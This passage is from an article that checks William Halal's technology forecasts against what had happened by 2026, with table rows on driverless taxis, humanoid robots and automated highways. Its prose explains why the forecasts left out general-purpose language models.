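| | | Driverless taxi open to the public | 2020 | 0 |
| | | Humanoids common in factories | Not by December 2026 | More than +6 |
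| Automated highways | 2025 ±5 | 30% of highway traffic | Not by December 2026 | More than +1 |

### What the list left out

None of the recovered entries describes a general-purpose language model. This is weak evidence about the 1998 forecast, because most of its software entries are unknown. The 2006 chart is better evidence because it covers all the fields. Its computing entries include smart phones, grid computing, optical and quantum computers and an "intelligent interface", but apparently not a program that could advise on any subject.

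Halal's 2004 description of talking computers came closest to what had arrived by 2026, but he was mainly describing a more comfortable way to use existing services. He said much less about where the computer would get the knowledge to answer.

In 2016, Halal and colleagues wrote that AI was taking off "after decades of failed promises". Halal's forecasts that year still gave dates for weak AI and for AI comparable to humans. The language models that spread from 2022 fit neither description well. They could write a contract, debug a program and explain a blood test, but they also made mistakes that no competent lawyer, programmer or doctor would make.

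The forecast understandably left out language models. In the 1990s a language model was a modest statistical component that helped speech recognisers choose between similar-sounding words, so someone scanning the literature for coming breakthroughs had little reason to include it. The forecast gave expert systems and speech recognition separate dates, and a planner who read them would have prepared for separate products from separate suppliers.
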